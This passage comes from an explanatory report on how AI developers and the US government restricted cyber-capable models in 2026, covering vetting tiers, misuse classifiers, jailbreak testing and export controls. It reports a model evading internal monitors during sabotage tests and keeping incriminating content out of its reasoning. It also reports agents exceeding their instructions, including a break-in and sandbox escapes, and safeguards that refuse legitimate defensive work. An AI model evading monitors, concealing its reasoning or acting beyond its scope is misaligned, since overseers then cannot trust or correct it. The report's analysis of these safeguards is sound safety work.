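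An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and all applicants describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a company's own testers must also show that the company has a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They back this up with professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Testing firms can rely on a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recent discovery, and there is a longer list of evidence for small firms that have neither. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they could not do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews their applications together with the US government.

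Anthropic can check much of this against public registries. It asks the organisation to attest that it meets other requirements, such as background checks on staff and control over their devices. An attestation won't expose a lie at the start, but it gives Anthropic clear grounds to expel a member who lied.

Members accept closer monitoring in return. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default, and its staff can review activity that automated systems flag. Members may use their access only on their own organisation's systems or in independent research that follows the rules of a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Work for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

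From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will require a sign-in method that resists phishing (the use of fake messages or websites to steal logins), and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys in that tier. It already requires members to replace keys at least every seven days. These rules guard against attackers who get round an identity check by stealing the account of somebody who has passed it.

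Anthropic may restrict or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that breaks its policies. In the upper two tiers, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants keep access to the public models and can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in early 2026 and added more tiers in April, reserving a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the users it had checked most thoroughly. In August it replaced these tiers with two levels, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue suits most defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for advanced research and for testing defences by attacking them.

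The two levels relaxed different safeguards. OpenAI uses filters to screen requests and also trains its models to refuse. In August, Blue members got GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Red members got a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often. OpenAI measured how often each version carried out requests for advanced hacking work, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

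Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model refused them anyway. OpenAI's test contained only advanced requests, so it provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defence. A model that complies with a request also may not do the work well. In another OpenAI test, of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than the ordinary Sol. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed.

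By late November OpenAI had extended the scheme to its newer models, with tighter rules for the strongest.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
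| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue is now much less useful for OpenAI's most capable models. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a Blue member faces the same safeguards as any other customer. This affects independent researchers most, because individuals can apply only for Blue, with a few exceptions. In August, however, OpenAI still described both levels as open to approved individuals. Anthropic, by contrast, lets individual researchers with Defense Access use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work.

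On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, which it rates "Critical" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026)). The model went first to selected Red customers. OpenAI checks their security set-up before switching the model on and accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

When OpenAI reviews an application, it considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion leaves a lot of room for judgement. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Since 1 September OpenAI has required individual members to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that a remote thief can't copy. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not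 resell their access or build it into products for customers. The relaxed mode is off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects.

OpenAI has published more about how members join than about how they are removed. Members agree to a Cyber Abuse Policy that forbids, among other things, exceeding the permission given by a system's owner. OpenAI can also restrict a user's access without closing the account. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)), so these users are in practice on a tier below the standard one.

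### Google's Fairwind Program

Google came later, announcing a small pilot in July and launching the Fairwind Program on 2 September with its Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber model. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, names governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms as the first to get access. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google then runs background checks on their security history and their "record of ethical operations", according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

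The model works with CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and repairing flaws in code. Members may use the model for authorised attack simulations, malware analysis and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to work out how it functions). They must limit access to their internal security teams, use phishing-resistant sign-in and track each employee's use. They may not share or sell access. Google says little publicly about how it would remove a member that broke these terms.

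### Giving out results instead of access

These checks make it hard to include organisations that have no security team to verify. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) proposed a way round this. It argued that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic and its partners therefore run Mythos in the background of security products, with an interface that accepts only a defined task. Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, examines a customer's code, lists the flaws and suggests fixes, and a person must approve each patch.

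OpenAI reaches smaller organisations through firms such as Accenture, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, which use its models in their products and on their clients' behalf. Access stays with the approved firm. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight. Anthropic is stricter. It accepts applications for products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

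This is probably the most practical way for a small utility or a hospital to benefit from a restricted model, but it moves some of the risk elsewhere. Attackers can also use a list of flaws, so a scanning service has to make sure that customers submit only code they are entitled to test. A security firm that serves hundreds of clients also becomes a more attractive target.

### Known failures

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group of unauthorised people got into Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. They got in through a contractor's environment. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access and had been using the model continuously,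 but not for cyberattacks.

Vetting applicants would not have stopped this group, because its members did not apply for access. People can also reach a model through a company's suppliers and contractors. The group apparently kept its access for about two weeks, which is more worrying than the initial entry, because unfamiliar users should have been fairly easy to notice among only a few dozen approved organisations. The intrusion seems to have been harmless mainly because of who the intruders were.

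A trustworthy member's agent can also go beyond what its user asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment" (a model pursuing something its operators don't want). OpenAI had its production safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Based on later testing, it believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). If so, relaxing safeguards for defenders may also weaken protection against their own agents.

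OpenAI advises Daybreak members to run such work in isolated environments and to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions before they take effect. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 is less likely to break out of closed test environments, though this finding comes from controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

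The three companies' published rules include no figures for attackers wrongly admitted or defenders wrongly turned away. Without these figures, outsiders can compare how strict the written entry requirements are, but not how well they work.

### What the restrictions cost defenders

The most immediate drawback is that models refuse some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that its public models "block most cyber work". Many defenders met high refusal rates across the leading models in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt harmless tasks, even ones unrelated to security, and that a flagged task running through the API would stop. It accepted that the safeguards would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses, but argued that without the safeguards Astra's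 abilities would make attackers more effective.

Approval reduces these interruptions but takes time. A two-day wait is a serious problem for a team that has just discovered an intruder, though not for one planning next month's work. An attacker's agent can do a great deal in two days, given that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to complete the whole of Zero Energy. Organisations that may need the relaxed safeguards in an emergency therefore have to apply beforehand, and under-resourced defenders are the least likely to have done so.

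*Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, described Anthropic's offer as fewer filters in exchange for closer surveillance. That monitoring creates a risk for defenders, because their prompts may describe unpatched holes in their own networks and the model provider keeps a copy for a month by default. Anthropic is preparing an option that keeps the data in storage the customer controls while automated checks still run on it. Until that option is ready, some organisations already exempt from data retention can keep their exemption.

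Verification is easier for large firms, which have staff to fill in applications, certificates to attach and sign-in systems that already meet the rules. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology firms, while federal agencies and critical infrastructure appeared less involved. Billions of people use those firms' software, so fixing it first protects many others. But a water company also runs old equipment and badly configured systems that fixes from Apple or Microsoft won't reach. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle argues that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. IAPS researchers writing in Lawfare found that neither Anthropic's small cohort nor OpenAI's broader programme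 came with a concrete plan for using access to provide protection where it was most needed.

Both companies have since partly addressed this criticism. Anthropic opened its lowest tier to individuals and volunteer maintainers, put Mythos into security products and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits. But credits only cover use of the models, and a hospital without engineers still needs someone to install the patches.

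Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that access to models had become a competitive advantage in the security industry, alongside talent and data. A security firm without access may lose clients to one that has it, and the AI companies that decide who gets access sell security products themselves. OpenAI's Fouad Matin had responded to this objection in April, telling reporters, according to Axios, that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" among defenders. OpenAI's policy then was to admit anyone who could pass verification. Its handling of GPT-6 Cyber is hard to reconcile with that policy, because even verified Red members have to wait for OpenAI to select them. Anthropic says it always meant to widen access as its safeguards improved, and the record from April to October mostly supports this.

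IAPS also argues that even well-meaning companies may misjudge which defenders face the greatest threat, because they design these programmes without the classified intelligence that governments have. Involving a government helps with that, but for defenders in other countries it matters which government is involved. Glasswing reached organisations in more than fifteen countries in June. Later, US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic first restored it to a set of American organisations. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was also open only to some American organisations until the October merger, according to the Korean-language summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). A power company in Seoul can now apply, but US officials will help review its application if it wants the highest tier.

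## Detecting and blocking misuse on the model provider's side

Most customers never join a verification programme and instead use the public version of a model, which has safeguards against helping attackers. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) concedes that nobody can guarantee to prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". OpenAI therefore relies on several layers of safeguards, each intended to catch some of what the others miss, and Anthropic does much the same.

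A customer might ask an AI agent to find out whether a flaw in a company's web server can be exploited, and to write code that proves it. Security testers routinely make this request to learn which repairs are urgent, but an attacker could make it in exactly the same words.

### The model's own refusal

The first layer of defence is training the model to decline harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training now includes simulated agent tasks based on records of real use, which teach the model to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers. The model can take the whole conversation into account, but it can't check what users say about themselves. If a user claims that a server's owner has approved a security test, the model can only judge whether that is plausible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are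 one model with different safeguards, reports that this model accepts such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. OpenAI tests its models against a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. It runs the test without the classifiers that protect the public product.

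| Model | Cyber jailbreaks refused | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |

Chance can't explain the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test probably exaggerates the improvement, because prompts designed to fool the older models were bound to lower those models' scores. To check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's high scores reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

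A refusal rate of 91.5% also gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, though, and several variants of one bad idea may all fail. In a second OpenAI test, which allows for retries, an attacking model converses with the target and adapts to its answers. The target passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra also beat the earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

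### Classifiers on text and on internal activity

A misuse classifier is a program that checks requests, answers or a model's internal activity for prohibited use. Because it is separate from the main model, it may detect misuse even when a false story has led the model to help. It can also examine the finished answer, which didn't exist when the model began responding.

OpenAI checks every conversation with Astra in two stages. First, a fast classifier flags messages about cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. A slower model that can reason about OpenAI's rules then classifies the answer to each flagged message using a catalogue of threats, and blocks it if the risk is high. This second stage is stricter than Astra's own training. For example, it restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents for users outside the trusted access programme.

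Other classifiers work on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it produces text. They can detect signs of a harmful answer before the answer appears. When they do, OpenAI pauses the output while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful, then blocks it or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

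Anthropic first screens all traffic to Fable 5.1 with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's output into account. Probes need little extra computing because they reuse activations the main model has already computed. This matters because a provider has to screen every message, and almost all of them are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers of this type, found that probes and text classifiers worked better in combination. Earlier changes in the same project had cut the extra computing by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness.

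A customer who asked Astra for a demonstration exploit against a web server would probably not get the code. According to OpenAI, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit under its standard safeguards, but 92% under the relaxed safeguards of Daybreak Blue, so the low rate was due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

On most interfaces, Anthropic passes a blocked Fable 5.1 request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an attacker can still get whatever help that model provides. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's hacking tests, so it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. Anthropic concludes that the public release of Fable 5.1 adds nothing to what attackers could already do with Opus 4.8.

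### Which requests to block

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples are ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** is part of a professional tester's daily work but looks just like an attack, as when somebody writes an exploit or moves from machine to machine inside a network. Fable 5 blocks this as well, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting it to people it trusts.
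- **Low-risk dual use** leans towards defence, for instance finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use** covers debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents and similar work. Any block here is probably a mistake.

The request about the web server is high-risk dual use, so an honest tester using the public version gets the same refusal as an attacker. Anthropic says the difference between them is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can't reliably determine either from the text.

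Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk requests. It maintains what it calls a safety margin, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

At launch, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the safeguards sent fewer than 5% of sessions to the weaker model. That figure is an upper limit on the total disruption but isn't a false-flag rate, because it includes correct blocks. It also includes blocked questions about biology and chemistry and averages over all customers, so security professionals presumably met far more blocks. Three weeks later, Anthropic tightened the classifiers, and the number of false flags rose.

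Fable 5.1, released in September, wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Opus 5, according to Anthropic. It lets everyone search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which software runs, because attackers often have only the compiled version. The block also affects defenders who need to examine a product without its source code.

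### How often testers get through

Within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government reacted with export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding more often. Because that percentage applies to one technique Anthropic already knew about, it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

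Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which use one method to unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. As of the end of June, nobody had reported one for Fable 5.

Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic had outside firms attack its safeguards.

| Tester | What it did | What it got |
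| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours of work and over 6,500 requests, aimed at exploits for publicly known flaws | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; in four sessions, one with the help of a second, weaker model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 manual and automated prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 files of flawed code | No working exploits |
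| Gray Swan | The same attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two of the dual-use questions |

Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own collection of harmful examples. This is weaker evidence than the outside tests because Anthropic both wrote the rules and trained the classifiers to apply them.

OpenAI used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra. Its testers could read the model's reasoning and the confidential safeguard rules, which outsiders can't. Jailbreaks OpenAI already knew about no longer led to working exploits on its benchmark, but the search found new ones that got Astra to help with exploits. OpenAI then added countermeasures. Four private firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

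These results show that getting past the safeguards now takes skill and persistence, but not that a determined group would fail. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours amount to about two weeks' work for one person, while the middle level of RAND's scale of attackers describes about ten experienced hackers working for several months. The AI companies also set the terms of much of this testing, including what counted as a successful attack.

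A plain count of jailbreaks mixes trivial ones with dangerous ones, and the industry has no common way to tell them apart. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 with help from partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools gets 0, however it scores on the other factors.

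Severity can therefore fall without any change in the model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The principle is sensible, but it also supports Anthropic's case that the June bypass was minor. The scale would be more credible if someone other than the developers applied it.

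### From single requests to accounts

A classifier that examines one conversation can miss a pattern that builds up over weeks. If the customer with the web server asks about one company, the most likely explanation is an ordinary security test. That explanation becomes much less likely if the same account asks about forty unrelated companies in a week, even though each request looks the same. For Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, and it gives its monitors even broader context for users it considers high-risk.

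Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human review. OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent and for escalation, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits. Human investigators can also draw on evidence from outside the conversations. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic scored the 832 banned accounts using classifier results, public reports and the company's own intelligence on attackers. Review at this level exposed GTG-1002, whose individual requests had looked legitimate.

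When an account looks suspicious, OpenAI can add monitoring, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or withdraw the most advanced cyber abilities. It can also switch the account to Astra's stricter setting for high-risk users, in which the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept. The customer with the web server would then also lose much routine security help, but could still use the model for other work. OpenAI reserves suspensions and bans for more serious cases.

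Banning an account ends all use of it, including requests too ordinary for any classifier to stop, but doesn't prevent the attacker from opening another. A ban aimed at one attacker can also cut off thousands of other people, because a business may serve all its app's users through a single API account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against that user alone. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will flag some valuable defensive work.

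### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 1,000,000 accounts do security work and 1,000 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 950 malicious accounts and 9,990 honest ones. Only about 9% of its 10,940 flags would be correct.

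In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching more attackers hardly improves this share, which is still only 9% with *s* at 100%. Cutting false flags from 1% to 0.1% of honest accounts raises it to 49%.

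If a second check on the flagged accounts has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps about 903 of the 950 attackers and only 100 of the 9,990 honest accounts, so 90% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the number of missed attackers roughly doubles, from 50 to 97. In practice the second check would probably do less well, because both checks are likely to flag an honest tester whose work looks like an attack. Developers can reduce such shared errors by training the checks separately, as OpenAI does with its safeguards against biological misuse.

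These numbers are also a reason to respond mildly to weak evidence. Banning everyone the first classifier flagged would remove more than ten honest customers for each attacker. If a person spent ten minutes on every flag, the reviews would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. The provider could apply stricter settings at once, with limited harm to honest users while the review continues, but the harm may be greater for a defender who loses help in the middle of an incident.

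No one can work out the real share from the published tests, which use collections of harmful and harmless examples. The share also depends on how many malicious accounts there are, and a provider knows only about the ones it has found.

### Operations spread over several providers

In the four Trajectory Labs sessions that ended with an exploit, Fable 5.1 produced only part of the material, and a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results on their own, which makes these cases less worrying as failures of Fable 5.1. But if another company had run the weaker model, neither provider would have had a full record of the attack.

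Providers can fill some of the gaps by sharing indicators, which are traces such as a network address that may identify the same attacker elsewhere. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic regularly passes indicators, descriptions of attackers' techniques and the results of investigations to partners in industry and government. In June Anthropic promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that they can be tested independently.

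OpenAI works with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading AI companies, to develop a shared understanding of threats and good practice. This helps a company design better classifiers, but finding a particular attacker among its customers requires a specific indicator. Indicators also go out of date, because an attacker who learns of a ban can change addresses and accounts. A warning that arrives after a week may be of very little use.

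### Limits on stored data

A classifier can check a request as it arrives without keeping a copy, but reviewing an account's history requires stored conversations. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers.

Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Some organisations are exempt. Forrester cautioned that safety monitoring and possible government access to the data had become closely linked. A month of records would cover a short campaign like the July 2026 ransomware case. If attackers spread their work over several months, the early records might be gone by the time investigators looked, unless something had led the provider to keep them.

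The design of the API also limits what a provider can detect and block. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a separate monitor for agents that go beyond their instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission. It is meant for cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no malicious user. The monitor examines the agent's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the conversation. But some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI can check each one on its own but can't link them into a sequence or automatically pause the agent.

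The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be over before the monitor can stop it. The monitor also depends partly on the agent's reasoning being an accurate record. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, but concluded that it needs ways to check a model without relying on the model's written reasoning.

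## Government control over the release of models

Developers normally decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough to release a model. In June 2026 the US government stepped in twice. It barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after the launch, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 Sol back from most customers.

### The tools a government has

A government that considers a model dangerous can limit it in several ways.

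- **Testing before release.** Government experts get the model early and measure what it can do. A law can require this, or the developer can agree to it. A bad result doesn't stop the release unless someone has the power, or enough influence, to act on it.
- **Export control.** A company needs a licence before it sends a technology abroad or, in some cases, shows it to a foreigner at home. This can take effect within hours.
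- **Conditions on who may be served.** The developer may release the model, but only to customers the government accepts. The condition can be part of a licence or an informal request.
- **Market powers.** A regulator orders the company to restrict or withdraw a product in the regulator's own territory, usually after an investigation.

Most of these assume that a company still controls the model. For an open-weight model, only a check before release can help.

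Limiting a model is only one response to AI-enabled attacks. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, RAND researchers Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) set out questions to help governments choose among responses. These cover seven areas: private-sector engagement, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. Export controls fall under commerce, and requests to developers fall under private-sector engagement. A government that works through all seven areas therefore has to compare blocking a model with, for example, prosecuting its users or cutting off their money. Hodgson and colleagues also recommend rehearsing such decisions in war games and building more AI expertise within government. The US government made its June decisions quickly, and two of them conflicted.

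### The executive order of 2 June

At first the US government relied on agreements. In early May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. Later that month the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on the subject. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

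The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a vetting system. They were to write classified tests of hacking ability for the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use in deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". They were also to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and choose with the government which "trusted partners" get the model early.

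Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to "other trusted partners", not to its public release as news reports often say. The public may therefore have to wait considerably longer. During the 30 days, only the government can use the model to look for weaknesses. Hospitals and software makers gain nothing from this period unless they later become partners.

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The legal journal Just Security argued that the order could not have done so without an existing law or a new one from Congress. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government over how officials apply it.

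### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

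The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. This cut off Americans too, including the organisations using Mythos 5 to defend critical software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The Amazon researchers' method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards prompted the recall. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. The company objected that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

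*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the legal basis was also weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in listed countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

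The harder legal question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

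The government would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which somebody copies some of a model's abilities by training a new model on many of its answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. With enough effort, an engineer can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules still don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The directive's legal basis was probably stronger for Anthropic's own foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged Commerce's theory, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

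On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

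Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Other developers could learn very little from this about how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic adds that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If CAISI thought so of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department needed to act so drastically, although this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion.

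### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had planned an open launch but limited the model to about 20 customers at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which would give officials much less control than approving each customer.

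OpenAI said that Sol didn't cross the company's risk threshold, but admitted that the model could pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction had lasted 12 days and was not based on any published rule, since the agencies were still writing the voluntary framework.

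The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that these steps together amount to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument on 26 June, calling the voluntary programme an involuntary approval system in practice. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system, but a company planning a launch that summer had good reason to treat a government request as nearly an order.

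### The rules in December 2026

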